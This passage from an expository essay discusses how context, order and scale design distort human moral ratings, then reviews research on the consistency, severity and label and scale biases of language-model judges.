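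In the lost-wallet case, a woman kept $80. Suppose a rater privately puts the wrongness of this at 40 on some underlying scale. The rater weights position and rank equally ($w = 0.5$) and reports wrongness from 1 (not at all wrong) to 7 (extremely wrong). The table shows how the rater would rate her act in three invented lists of five acts.

| Underlying wrongness of the five acts | Position of the wallet | Rank of the wallet | Rating of the wallet |
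|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 10, 20, **40**, 50 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 5.65 |
| 0, 10, 20, **40**, 100 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 4.45 |
| 0, **40**, 70, 90, 100 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 2.95 |

The rater's opinion of the wallet case stays the same throughout. Replacing one act with an atrocity widens the range and lowers the rating by 1.2 points. Filling the list with other serious wrongs lowers it by another 1.5 points, even though the mildest and worst acts don't change.

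The formula has an awkward consequence for averages. Ranks always average one half, so the average judgment is

$$\bar{J} = 0.5 + \frac{w(\bar{S} - M)}{D}$$

where $\bar{S}$ is the average underlying wrongness of the cases, $M$ is the midpoint between the mildest and the worst, and $D$ is the distance between those two. Only the shape of the distribution matters, because adding 20 to the wrongness of every case leaves $\bar{J}$ unchanged. If one group of people rated model P's responses and another group rated model Q's, and each of Q's responses was worse than its counterpart by the same amount, both models would get the same average. That is the extreme case, in which raters think of nothing but the responses in front of them. Real raters also remember other things.

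Parducci tested the prediction in a 1968 experiment with small sums of money, the same year that *The Relativism of Absolute Judgments* (1968) presented this line of work to general readers. Participants turned over cards to win small payoffs and rated their satisfaction with each one from 1 to 7. In one condition the payoffs ran from 1 to 21 cents and were mostly high. In the other they ran from 7 to 27 cents and were mostly low. Everyone won 14 cents per trial on average, but the average rating was 4.5 in the first condition and 3.4 in the second. With $w = 0.5$, the formula predicts 4.5 and 3.5. None of the 30 people in the second condition had an average rating as high as 4.5.

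Parducci reports the same pattern for the size of squares, the number of dots and the sweetness of drinks. Moral judgment is very different from satisfaction with a few cents, but the relativity of rating scales seems to produce even stranger results in moral ratings.

### A cruel prank and a war crime

Chituc, Crockett and Scholl (2026), in *How to show that a cruel prank is worse than a war crime*, ran nine experiments using ordinary labelled scales and showed that people's ratings can make a humiliating prank look as immoral as, or more immoral than, an internationally recognised war crime involving murder. The result depends on separate groups rating the two acts. Chituc explains that people who rate both put the war crime higher. Presumably somebody who sees only the prank compares it with other pranks and finds it among the worst, while somebody who sees only the war crime compares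 it with other war crimes.

The nonsensical result disappeared when the researchers switched to magnitude estimation, in which people rate each act as a multiple of a reference case. If the reference counts as 10, an act that seems three times as wrong gets 30, and one that seems half as wrong gets 5. With an explicit moral reference, people rated the war crime as worse whether they saw the acts together or separately.

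The researchers then applied magnitude estimation to a recent study of moral luck, the idea that people's blameworthiness can depend on things outside their control. For example, two drivers may be equally drunk, but only one happens to hit a child. Magnitude estimation supported essentially the opposite conclusion to the labelled scale. This matters more for ordinary research than the prank result, because a wrong conclusion about moral luck is not obviously absurd and could be mistaken for a real finding.

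Separate groups do sometimes rate cases in the expected order, however. Geiser, Silver and Small (2025), in *Reluctance to Downplay*, asked 1,168 Americans how much two celebrities accused of sexual misconduct should be punished, from 0 ("no punishment") to 10 ("the death penalty"). More than 80 women had accused the film producer Harvey Weinstein of violent sexual assault, and five had accused the comedian Louis CK of milder misconduct. People who saw Louis CK first gave him 4.92, and people who saw Weinstein first gave him 7.57, which is 2.65 points higher.

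One likely reason is that both cases belong to the same category, so they bring similar comparisons to mind. The punishment scale also has unusually definite ends. The danger is greatest when a dataset mixes categories, such as a set of AI responses that includes rude jokes, bad medical advice and instructions for making weapons.

### Starting from the worse case

Seeing both cases can also make people distinguish less between them. In the celebrity experiment, people who began with Louis CK rated Weinstein 2.93 points higher on average. People who began with Weinstein rated Louis CK only 2.09 points lower, a smaller gap than that between the two groups' first ratings.

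Geiser and colleagues found this asymmetry repeatedly in seven experiments with 6,075 participants. The table shows how often participants treated the milder and the worse case alike. In the side-by-side tasks, "scaling up" means asking which case deserves more punishment or is more wrong, and "scaling down" means asking which deserves less or is less wrong.

| Task | Scaling up | Scaling down |
|---|---|---|
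| Punishment of the two celebrities, 0 to 10 | 5.8% | 16.8% |
| Prison sentence in years, cases with different numbers of victims or targets | 23.4% | 62.9% |
| Punishment of the same cases, 1 to 11 | 50.0% | 66.2% |
| Prison sentence in years, cases with different kinds of harm | 15.0% | 40.0% |
| Punishment of the same cases, 1 to 11 | 28.5% | 42.4% |
| Side by side: punishment | 34.8% | 59.9% |
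| Side by side: moral wrongness | 77.1% | 85.3% |

The researchers' explanation is that people don't want to seem, or feel, as if they are excusing an assault by calling it less bad than another. In the first of three tests of this, they asked about two drunk drivers, one who had killed one pedestrian and one who had killed three. When people said what punishment the drivers *should* get, the share choosing equal punishment rose from 27.2% under the "more" question to 45.8% under the "less" question. When people predicted what a court *would* do, it rose from 12.5% to 16.6%, a difference that could easily be chance. So people can see the difference in severity when asked the "less" question, but are less willing to express it as their own view.

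Second, the researchers compared 12 kinds of offence. The asymmetry was largest for school shootings and sexual assault, and close to zero for teachers who feed children an allergen, although people rated that case as very harmful. The asymmetry tended to be larger for offences where people thought more strongly that being unconcerned would make someone a bad person (the two rankings had a correlation of 0.88). With only 12 offences, that correlation is a rough estimate.

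In the third test, observers rated the morality of a person who had compared two celebrities accused of sexual assault. When the question was whether the worse offender deserved more punishment, they gave someone who agreed 5.51 out of 7 and someone who disagreed 3.58. When the question was whether the milder offender deserved less punishment, they gave someone who agreed 4.42 and someone who disagreed 5.16. Agreeing expresses the same opinion under both wordings but was rated higher under the first, so people who hold that opinion have good reason to prefer the first wording.

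Geiser and colleagues acknowledge that conversational habits may explain part of the side-by-side result, since "less wrong" sounds odd when both acts are terrible. They also acknowledge that judgments about what should happen may feel more subjective than predictions about courts. Under any of these explanations, anyone collecting ratings will probably get more ties by asking "which response is less harmful?" than by asking "which response is more harmful?"

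### What the previous case does

In the celebrity experiment, people rated Louis CK's offence as worse when they had just rated Weinstein (5.49) than when they saw Louis CK first (4.92). Range-frequency theory predicts the opposite, that a lesser offence should look milder after a terrible one. Weinstein's rating did move as the theory predicts, from 7.57 when he came first to 7.85 when he came second.

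Experiments on trolley dilemmas show a similar one-way effect. In the Switch case, a runaway trolley will kill five workers unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In the Push case, someone can stop it only by pushing a man off a bridge into its path. *Moral Judgments Depend on Information Presentation* (Leloup, Meert and Samson, 2018) summarises a series of studies in which people were less willing to accept diverting the trolley if they had just judged the Push case. Judging the Switch case first made no difference to how they judged the Push case. The paper discusses an explanation from Wiegmann and Waldmann, who think that a clear case changes how people read an ambiguous one. In their view, people who have just condemned the push notice that diverting the trolley also sacrifices someone.

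Contrast and carry-over are both real, and they can push the same rating in opposite directions. Contrast may dominate in a long series, where raters are mostly working out how to spread their answers over the scale, while carry-over may dominate in a pair, where a rater who gives the second case a lower number visibly makes light of it. This is a guess, and it doesn't settle how the tenth scenario in a list of 25 is affected, so the formula is not a sound way to correct moral ratings for the effect of neighbouring scenarios.

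The order of the facts within a case matters much less. Leloup and colleagues had 37 students assign 0 to 6 punishment tokens in each of 64 everyday stories, varying whether the story gave the person's intention or the outcome first. Students punished harmful intentions slightly more when the intention came last (3.86 against 3.74), and punished harmless outcomes slightly less when the outcome came last (1.69 against 1.86). For comparison, whether the person meant any harm changed the average by 2.91 tokens. In a second experiment, asking first how wrong an action was changed the punishment ratings, but asking first about punishment didn't change the wrongness ratings.

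Order effects are also hard to detect from a reliability coefficient. In the celebrity data, order accounts for only about 2% of the variance in people's ratings of Louis CK. But if every rater sees the cases in the same order, the average rating shifts by half a point. Averaging over more raters doesn't remove this error, because they all share it.

### Room at the top, and what the labels refer to

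A bounded scale can also hide distinctions that people are willing to make. In one of the prison-sentence experiments, Geiser and colleagues had the same participants give a sentence in years and a rating from 1 to 11. When participants judged the milder case first, they gave both cases the same sentence 23.4% of the time but the same rating 50.0% of the time. Their first rating was above the midpoint 85% of the time, which left little room to go up. When they judged the worse case first and had plenty of room to go down, the percentages were almost the same (62.9% for sentences and 66.2% for ratings).

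Birnbaum (1972), who also studied ratings of misdeeds in pairs, gives average ratings for single misdeeds alongside values from Thurstone scaling, which infers distances from the spread of people's answers. A gap of 0.90 points near the top of the rating scale corresponds to 1.84 Thurstone units, while a gap of 0.93 points near the middle corresponds to only 0.36. If the Thurstone values are right, a point near the top of the scale represents about five times as large a difference in wrongness as a point near the middle. Thurstone scaling makes its own assumptions, but this result is another reason to doubt that equal gaps in ratings mean equal differences in wrongness.

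Scales that run from very wrong to very virtuous may also have uneven steps. *Is an eye truly for an eye?*, by Tan, Anderson and Basu, reports four experiments with 1,617 people. When two people had done similar acts of different magnitude, observers saw a greater difference in their moral responsibility if the acts were good than if they were bad. If the same is true of ratings on a slider from -10 to +10, a step below zero would stand for a bigger difference in what somebody did than a step above it.

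The best evidence on how changing a scale's labels affects ratings comes from research on emotions. Earlier researchers had used labelled scales to argue that women experience anger more intensely than men. In *The El Greco Fallacy, this Time with Feeling*, Chituc and Scholl (2025) got the same result with a labelled scale, but the difference reliably disappeared on the general Labeled Magnitude Scale. That scale comes from taste research, and its top usually stands for the strongest sensation of any kind, not just the strongest anger.

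The fallacy is named after the painter El Greco, whose elongated figures one theory attributed to astigmatism that made him see the world stretched. But he would have seen his canvas stretched too, so the two distortions would have cancelled out. In the same way, people who feel all anger more strongly also have a stronger idea of "very intense anger", so an ordinary scale shouldn't show their extra intensity. Chituc notes that the sample was large enough to detect a small difference between men and women (0.14 standard deviations) with 99% probability.

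The argument about ratings of anger also applies to moral ratings, though the two may not behave exactly alike. A person who finds every kind of wrongdoing more appalling than other people do may also mean something more appalling by "extremely wrong", and so give the same 6 as everyone else.

### Can people judge in ratios?

Magnitude estimation has serious critics, mostly from psychophysics. Mertens, Mertens and Lerche (2021), in *On the difficulty to think in ratios*, point out that the response scale is lopsided. With a reference of 10, ratings of weaker stimuli must fit between 0 and 10, while ratings of stronger ones have no upper limit. Stimuli a fifth and a tenth as strong as the reference get 2 and 1, and stimuli five and ten times as strong get 50 and 100. People who think in differences rather than ratios will hesitate to put 50 points between the strong pair when they put only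 one between the faint pair.

To test this, they had 20 people rate the brightness of gray rectangles against a reference, both in the normal way and with the numbers reversed, so that smaller meant brighter. Someone judging ratios would give mirror-image answers. Instead, participants rated bright rectangles more extremely, and dark ones less extremely, when the numbers were reversed. In a second experiment, 34 people first said whether a rectangle was brighter or darker than the reference and then by how much, always using numbers above 10. The relationship between actual and perceived brightness, normally a marked curve, now looked straight. A third experiment, with 36 people, found a similar but weaker straightening for the redness of colours.

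The curve in question is Stevens' power law, named after the psychologist S. S. Stevens, who popularised the method:

$$\psi = kI^a$$

Here $I$ is the physical intensity, $\psi$ is the perceived intensity, $k$ is a constant and the exponent $a$ sets the curvature. Mertens and colleagues cite exponents for loudness ranging from 0.24 to 0.85 across experiments. A tenfold increase in intensity sounds 1.7 times as loud with the lowest exponent and 7.1 times as loud with the highest. The exponent tends to be smaller when the stimuli cover a wider range, or when the reference is close to one end of that range. One review attributed 30% of the variation in exponents to the range alone. So magnitude estimates also depend on the surrounding cases, even when people are given a reference.

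A deeper objection is that "twice as wrong" may not mean anything definite. Hagerty and Birnbaum (1978) relay an argument by the psychologist Warren Torgerson that people may have only one way of comparing two stimuli, whether the instructions ask for ratios or differences. Suppose people say that an assault compares to a theft as the theft compares to a lie. A researcher could treat each comparison as a ratio of two and score the lie, theft and assault 1, 2 and 4, or treat it as an equal step and score them 0, 1 and 2. The answers fit both scales, so choosing between them requires other evidence.

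Starting from a ranking of 20 violations, *Moral severity is represented as a domain-general magnitude* argues that people represent moral severity much as they represent other quantities. If so, the task would be less artificial, but people can have a sense of magnitude and still be bad at turning it into multiples.

Many uses of these ratings don't need accurate ratios. Power-law distortions change the spacing between ratings but not their order, so they wouldn't explain why the war crime is rated worse than the prank. They could, however, make claims about how much worse it is inaccurate. A researcher who wants to make such claims could at least use the two-step procedure, which asks first whether an act is worse or milder than the reference and then by how many times.

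Open-ended numbers also need careful averaging. When Geiser and colleagues let people name any prison sentence, the answers went up to 100 million years. One such answer among a thousand 20-year sentences would raise the ordinary average to about 100,000 years. The geometric average, which is calculated by averaging logarithms, would rise only to 20.3 years. But zero has no logarithm, and it is the obvious answer for an act that isn't wrong.

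### What the remedies cost

A reference case keeps raters from switching to a different comparison class, even if each person rates only one act. But raters must agree on how wrong the reference is. Suppose the reference is eating factory-farmed meat, set at 10 points. Two people privately put the wrongness of a burglary at 40, but one puts eating the meat at 5 and the other at 20. The first will rate the burglary 80 and the second 20, so their ratings will differ fourfold even though they agree about burglary. Researchers should therefore choose an uncontroversial reference, such as a petty theft.

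The severity of the reference case matters too. If people resist scaling down, a terrible reference will probably push the ratings of milder cases together, which is a reason to choose a fairly mild one. But references near the bottom of the range flattened the curves in psychophysics. Using several references spread over the range is probably the least bad option, though it requires longer instructions and adds more anchors.

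Another remedy is to show raters all the items before they rate any, so they know the range and don't have to guess what is coming. This is practical for 25 scenarios but not for 5,000 responses. The ratings also still depend on which items are in the set. In the invented lists above, including one atrocity moved the wallet's rating from 5.65 to 4.45, and previewing the list would not prevent that. Researchers can detect such shifts by putting the same few linking acts in every batch, though each one takes up a rating that could have gone to a new item.

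Having the same people rate every case was enough to put the war crime back above the prank. It also cancels a rater's general harshness, since a harsh person is harsh about both acts. But it takes more of each person's time, and one case can influence the next. Randomising the order spreads that influence evenly over the items without removing it. In the celebrity experiment, the gap averaged about 2.5 points across the two orders, halfway between the gap when people scaled up and the gap when they scaled down. There is no obvious reason to think that this average is correct.

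Within-person designs can also show participants what the study is testing. Someone who reads about two equally drunk drivers, one lucky and one unlucky, can see that luck is the only difference and may rate them the same on principle. In a between-person design, each participant reads about only one driver and can't make this comparison, so the rating may instead reflect a reaction to a single event. Researchers have to decide whether the rating is supposed to capture that reaction or a considered principle.

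## How stable are a model judge's ratings when the run, the model or the scale changes?

A language model starts each conversation with no memory of earlier ones, unless a developer supplies the history. Researchers can therefore collect dozens of independent ratings of the same act from a model judge, which they can't do with a person, and average them to estimate the true score. They can also change the model or the scale while keeping everything else the same. Most experiments of this kind concern the general quality of essays, summaries and chatbot answers. Those about morality mostly collect verdicts or choices instead of numbers.

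### The same judge, run again

In *Normative Evaluation of Large Language Models with Everyday Moral Dilemmas*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) gave seven models 10,826 posts from "Am I the Asshole", a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask strangers who was at fault. The possible verdicts were that the poster was at fault, the other party was, both were, neither was, or more information was needed. Six models judged every post three times, and GPT-4 judged each one twice. Each model's verdicts were moderately to highly consistent across runs.

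The ratings were not perfectly consistent, partly because of temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words. At 0 the model always picks the most likely next word, while at 1 it samples words in proportion to their probabilities.

Yagubyan measured the effect of rerunning a judge in more detail, using GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini at a temperature of 1. Each judge compared two answers to each of 29 questions 50 times, with the order shuffled, and also scored every answer 50 times on its own from 1 to 10. The flip rate is the share of comparisons that depart from the judge's most common verdict:

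$$\mathrm{FR} = 1 - \frac{\max(n_A, n_B, n_{\text{tie}})}{N}$$

Here $N$ is the number of comparisons, and $n_A$, $n_B$ and $n_{\text{tie}}$ count the wins for each answer and the ties. The average flip rate was 13.3% for GPT-4o-mini and 13.9% for GPT-4.1-mini, but the medians were only 4% and 6% because a minority of questions accounted for most of the flips. For each judge, 8 of the 29 questions had flip rates above 20%, and one reached 56%, which was possible only because ties were allowed. On the two questions about ethics, GPT-4o-mini never changed its verdict, while GPT-4.1-mini had an average flip rate of 27%. Two questions are far too few to show whether ethics is harder to judge than other subjects.

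Some of the flips may not be random. A judge that always prefers the answer it reads first will flip about 50% of the time when the order is shuffled, even though its behaviour is predictable.

The intraclass correlation of scores across runs was 0.58 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.77 for GPT-4.1-mini. A single score typically differed from the judge's own average by 0.6 points, which gives a margin of error of about 1.2 points for one score and about 1.7 points for the difference between two. The paired answers' average scores were only 0.19 points apart for one judge and 0.36 for the other, so a single 8 against a single 9 is very weak evidence of which answer the judge would favor over many runs.

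Yet in head-to-head comparisons the judges kept naming winners. Yagubyan concludes that forced choices amplify differences that barely exist. Another explanation is that comparing may be a more sensitive test than scoring. A person can see that one grey is darker than another and still give both an 8 for darkness. About a third of the pairs had a flip rate of zero, meaning the judge gave the same verdict all 50 times, which would almost never happen if it were choosing at random between equally good answers. A few of these unanimous verdicts may have been ties, but most probably weren't.

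Yagubyan deliberately chose pairs of similar, high quality, with average ratings of 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. This lowers the ICCs. Across both judges, the variance was about 0.44 between questions and about 0.36 between runs. If the true-score variance were 4, as it might be for a mix of minor and monstrous acts, the same run-to-run error would give a reliability of 0.92.

Lowering the temperature to 0 cut the average flip rate to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. One question still had a flip rate of 50%, probably because of small numerical differences in how the provider's computers process each request. Majority voting also helps. A single verdict matched the majority of 50 runs 86.6% of the time, compared with about 90% for a majority vote of three runs, and reaching 95% took 11 runs.

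Taking a majority vote over repeated runs helps least when the judge is almost evenly split between two answers, which is also when a single run is least reliable. If a judge favours answer A in 95% of runs, a vote of three picks A 99% of the time. If it favours A in 55% of runs, a vote of 11 picks A only 63% of the time. For such a pair, reporting a near tie is more informative than doing enough runs to find a winner.

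### Typos, synonyms and item response theory

Rerunning an identical prompt doesn't measure variation caused by its wording. When Yagubyan reworded the judges' instructions but kept their meaning, the majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases.

In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) studied how sensitive model judges are to changes in their prompt. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of exam questions and the ability of students together from the pattern of answers. In their study, the rated texts take the place of the students, and versions of the judge's prompt take the place of the questions. They used four versions: the original, one with typos, one with extra line breaks and one with five words replaced by synonyms.

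The researchers used the graded response model, which gives the probability that a text receives at least a certain rating:

$$P(Y_{pj} \ge k \mid \theta_j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_p(\theta_j - \beta_{pk})}}$$

$Y_{pj}$ is the rating of text $j$ under prompt $p$, and $\theta_j$ is the text's underlying quality according to this judge. The threshold $\beta_{pk}$ is the quality at which a text has an even chance of being rated $k$ or higher. The discrimination $\alpha_p$ sets how sharply that probability rises around the threshold.

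Suppose $\alpha_p$ is 2 and the threshold for a rating of 4 is 1. A text of quality 1 then has a 50% chance of getting at least a 4, and a text of quality 2 has an 88% chance. If a typo in the prompt raises the threshold to 1.5, the first text's chance drops to 27%. In the model, this drop is an effect of the prompt, since the text hasn't changed.

Choi and colleagues then test each judge in two ways. For prompt consistency, they calculate how much the estimated quality varies among texts with the same rating, do this for each version of the prompt, and divide the standard deviation of the four results by their mean. A judge passes if the ratio, $C_V$, is at most 0.10. The second test is marginal reliability:

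$$\rho = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta_j)}{\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta_j) + \mathbb{E}[\sigma_j^2]}$$

where $\hat\theta_j$ is the estimated quality of text $j$ and $\sigma_j^2$ is the uncertainty of that estimate. The pass mark is 0.70.

None of the seven judges passed both tests on every criterion, even at a temperature of 0. GPT-4o passed when rating the helpfulness of AI responses, with a $C_V$ of 0.08 and a reliability of 0.84, while GPT-4o-mini failed with 0.30 and 0.67.

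More detailed instructions and step-by-step reasoning sometimes made ratings much more consistent. Together they cut GPT-4o's $C_V$ from 0.28 to 0.01 when it rated how natural a dialogue sounded. But adding step-by-step reasoning to the detailed prompt made GPT-4o-mini less consistent on all five dialogue criteria, and its $C_V$ for naturalness rose from 0.21 to 0.47. Moving from a 3-point to a 5-point scale raised GPT-4o's reliability on naturalness from 0.57 to 0.95, but a 7-point scale brought no consistent further gain.

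Choi and colleagues take a reliability below 0.70 to mean that a model lacks the basic ability to judge. Zhu objects that reliability also depends on how much the texts differ, and the results seem to support this. On the yes/no question of whether a chatbot's reply was understandable, all seven judges had reliabilities between 0.34 and 0.53. Large models can surely recognise an understandable sentence, so it is more likely that almost every reply was understandable, which left few differences to detect.

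### A different judge

In the Reddit experiment, each model's repeated judgments agreed with one another much more than with other models' judgments. For example, one poster's sister, who had social anxiety, asked the poster to go into a shop and buy an emergency contraceptive, and the poster told her to get it herself. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 assigned blame to the poster, Claude Haiku and PaLM 2 to the sister, Gemma to both, and GPT-4 and Mistral to neither.

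The models are each steady but agree little with one another, like raters C and D, whose opposite ratings came from lasting convictions. Rerunning each model would not bring them closer together. Sachdeva and van Nuenen suggest that differences in training have given the models fundamentally different approaches to moral reasoning. That may be true, but two models could also see a quarrel in the same way and differ over how bad behaviour must be before it deserves a label like "asshole". We can't tell from the verdicts alone whether the models differ in values or in severity.

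Model judges can differ widely in how severely they mark essays. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 judges from four providers mark 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam. Each judge marked every essay three times on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The judges' average marks ranged from 30 points above the human marks (Llama 3.3 70B) to 189 points below them (Claude Sonnet 4.6), a spread of 219 points. On four sets of English essays, the gap between the mildest and harshest of 11 judges was 15% to 33% of the scale, while two trained human markers differed by about 1%.

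Part of that contrast comes from comparing the extremes of 11 judges with a single pair of people. Even after allowing for this, the judges' severity varied 8 to 15 times as much as the humans' did.

Correlation with human marks doesn't show any of this. The 12 judges' correlations on the Portuguese essays fell between 0.47 and 0.56, so a developer choosing a judge by correlation would have seen little difference between them.

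Because every judge marked every essay three times, the data also allow the split that separated people's lasting views from day-to-day noise:

| Source of variation in the Portuguese marks | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Differences between essays, including their topics | 60.2% |
| Judges' general severity | 16.7% |
| Judges' lasting views of particular essays or topics | 15.3% |
| Differences between runs | 7.8% |

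Four fifths of the disagreement about an essay therefore comes from lasting differences between judges. In the sacrificial dilemmas, about two thirds of the disagreement between people lasted for a week. The comparison is rough, because essays are not dilemmas and the people had a week in which to change. Averaging unlimited runs of one essay judge would remove only the 7.8%. Much of that 7.8% came from the temperature of 0.7, but changing the temperature to 0 moved each judge's average mark by no more than 9 points.

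Updating a judge can change its severity nearly as much as replacing it with a competitor's model:

| Change of judge | Change in average mark, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | -133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | -19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | -71 |

Before collecting the data, Sunkavalli predicted that updates would shift severity but leave a measure of agreement with human marks roughly unchanged. But agreement clearly changed in four of the five cases. A developer who tracks agreement might therefore notice an update, but wouldn't know from agreement alone whether the new judge was harsher or milder.

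If a company scores its chatbot's ethics every quarter and its judge is updated in between, the chatbot can seem to become more or less ethical without having changed. Anthropic's comparisons of average audit scores are safest when the same version of the judge has scored every model. A developer may not always be able to arrange this, because a provider can withdraw access to a model, as Claude Sonnet 4's provider did halfway through Sunkavalli's study.

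One of several remedies Sunkavalli tested was to have people mark a small set of anchor essays and then shift each judge's marks by its average error on them. The typical error, measured against human marks, fell from 191 points to 167 with 10 anchors and 160 with 100. Adjusting the spread of the marks as well reduced it to 154. The remaining error is large because judges also disagree about particular essays. On two of the four English sets, all 11 judges were also relatively harsher towards better essays, and applying the same correction to every essay cannot fix that.

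To detect shifts caused by an update, the old and new versions can mark the same essays. Twenty essays were enough to detect four of the five shifts with at least 86% probability. The smallest shift, 19 points, required about 100 essays.

The audit also looked for halo, the spread of a general impression into separate sub-scores. It remains unclear whether the judges show as much halo as trained markers. A first comparison suggested that they show as much or more, but when Sunkavalli compared them on the same English essays, no judge showed more than the more halo-prone of the two human markers. Asking for each sub-score in a separate call roughly halved the median leftover correlation between sub-scores, from 0.31 to 0.16. Developers who request a dozen ethical sub-scores in one call may therefore get the same general impression repeated in each score.

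### "Case 1" and "(A)"

Even the names of the options can change a model's moral choice. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) repeated an earlier study by Takemoto based on the Moral Machine, a set of dilemmas about a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. In each scenario, the model chooses between "Case 1" and "Case 2", which spare different people or pets. Takemoto had used these choices to estimate, for example, whether models preferred to save the young or the old, and humans or pets.

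Oh and Demberg got almost exactly the same preferences from Llama-2-7B-chat, a small model from 2023, when they used the original labels and 50,000 scenarios. When they relabelled the options "(A)" and "(B)", the model nearly always chose "(B)" or gave no valid answer, and its apparent preferences almost entirely reversed. When they kept the original labels but put "Case 2" first, it strongly favoured the option labelled "Case 1".

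A habit of choosing one label can look like a moral preference because some kinds of people appeared more often under one label than the other. Suppose 100 scenarios pit young people against old people, and the option that saves the young comes first in 60 of them. A model that always picks the first option saves the young 60% of the time and seems to favor them. If new labels make it always pick the second option, it saves the young 40% of the time and seems to favor the old.

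Oh and Demberg therefore generated a balanced set, on which some models showed no significant preference on several dimensions. Balancing keeps a model's habit of favouring a particular position or label from looking like a moral preference, but the model still has the habit. Small changes to the prompt could also still shift the preferences of every model they tested. Researchers who use model judges for moral choices should at least show each pair in both orders and with more than one set of labels.

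### Turning the scale upside down

The numbers on a rating scale are labels too. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, tested whether judges follow the words attached to a number or the number itself. They took scales on which 5 meant "excellent" and reversed them, so that 1 meant "excellent" and 5 "very poor". Everything else in the prompt stayed the same. They then converted each reversed score $s^r$ back to the original direction:

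$$\tilde{s}^{\,r} = (s_{\min} + s_{\max}) - s^r$$

On a 5-point scale, a reversed rating $s^r$ converts to $6 - s^r$ on the normal scale. A judge that follows the scale's wording gives an excellent answer a 5 on the normal scale and a 1 on the reversed scale, and $6 - 1 = 5$, so the scores match. A judge that tends to give a 4 regardless of the wording gives a 4 both times, and the second converts to a 2.

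Some mismatches would occur even without the reversal, because judges don't always repeat themselves. The researchers therefore ran the normal scale twice and subtracted:

$$\Delta = A_{\text{floor}} - A_{\text{flip}}$$

$A_{\text{floor}}$ is the share of scores that match exactly between the two normal runs, and $A_{\text{flip}}$ is the share that match between a normal and a reversed run. The difference $\Delta$ is the extra disagreement that comes with the reversal. The table gives results for five of the seven judges on a benchmark of news summaries:

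| Judge | Two normal runs | Normal and reversed | Extra disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.977 | 0.808 | 0.169 |
| gpt-5.4 | 0.862 | 0.819 | 0.042 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 0.782 | 0.705 | 0.077 |
| gpt-5-mini | 0.796 | 0.755 | 0.042 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.901 | 0.652 | 0.249 |

Gemma ranks sixth of the seven judges by extra disagreement, although it ranks second in the middle column of figures, about level with gpt-5.4. Gemma almost always gives the same rating when rerun, so nearly all its mismatches come from reversing the scale. Most of gpt-5.4's mismatches would have happened without the reversal.

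The extra disagreement was above zero in 34 of the 35 combinations of seven judges and five benchmarks. It exceeded 0.02, the smallest effect the researchers treated as meaningful, in 30 of them. All the judges ran at a temperature of 0.

A developer also needs to see the repeat agreement, because even a poor judge can show a small difference. A judge that picked one of five scores at random would match itself 20% of the time whether or not the scale was reversed, so reversing the scale would add no disagreement.

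None of the benchmarks was about morality, but one included safety, which was its second most affected criterion. Criteria that a judge can check against a text, such as whether a summary is faithful to the article, tended to be the least affected. Kim and colleagues suggest that judges rely on the numbers more when making a holistic judgment, though they note that safety doesn't fit this explanation well because it had fairly explicit criteria.

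A high number is good on some ethical scales, such as the acceptability scale used for the wallet, and bad on others, such as the jailbreak scale. Reversing a scale changes less than switching from acceptability to harm, because the wording of the question stays the same. If a judge doesn't rate consistently when a scale is reversed, its harm scores probably can't be converted into acceptability scores by subtraction.

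To remedy this, Kim and colleagues averaged a score from the normal scale with a converted score from the reversed scale. This improved agreement with human ratings in 13 of 14 combinations, but averaging any two runs also removes some noise. They therefore compared this mixture with the average of two normal runs and the average of two reversed runs, using four judges on five benchmarks. The mixture was not clearly better than both in any of the 20 combinations. On one benchmark, the mixture beat two normal runs by 2.84 percentage points for Gemma but beat two reversed runs by only 0.19, so the reversed scale may suit Gemma better there.

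Mixing normal and reversed scales cancels a bias only if it raises ratings on one scale as much as it lowers them on the other. If ratings are a point too high on the normal scale and accurate on the reversed scale, the average is still half a point too high.

### Favourite numbers

Adding one to every number on a scale can change how closely a model's ratings agree with people's, though it should matter even less than reversing the scale. The scales 0 to 4, 1 to 5, 2 to 6 and 3 to 7 all have five equal steps in the same order. In *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Fujinuma (2025) had small models rate the coherence of summaries on each scale and compared their ratings with human ratings using the Spearman correlation, which depends only on how the summaries rank. For Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation was 0.384 on the 0 to 4 scale, 0.309 on 1 to 5, 0.257 on 2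 to 6 and 0.426 on 3 to 7.

Models seem to have favourite numbers. On the 2 to 6 scale, the Llama models gave far too many 4s, and two of the smaller Qwen models gave too many 2s. Fujinuma noticed that models from the same family shared these habits and used a small relative to correct a larger judge. Contrastive decoding, as this is called, gives each possible score the value

$$\log p_{\text{main}} - \lambda \log p_{\text{asst}}$$

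where $p_{\text{main}}$ and $p_{\text{asst}}$ are the probabilities that the judge and its small assistant assign to the score, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction. Suppose the judge gives a 4 a probability of 0.5 and a 3 a probability of 0.4, while the assistant, which likes 4s, gives them 0.8 and 0.1. With $\lambda$ at 0.5, the 4 is worth -0.58 and the 3 is worth 0.24, so the answer changes to 3.

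For Qwen2.5-14B, the method raised the average correlation over the four scales from 0.392 to 0.438. The gain was largest on the 2 to 6 scale, where the judge had done worst (from 0.313 to 0.426), and almost zero on the ordinary 1 to 5 scale (from 0.468 to 0.470). For Llama-3.1-8B, the method made the results slightly worse on two of the scales. Someone free to choose the scale could get most of the benefit by testing a few and keeping the best.

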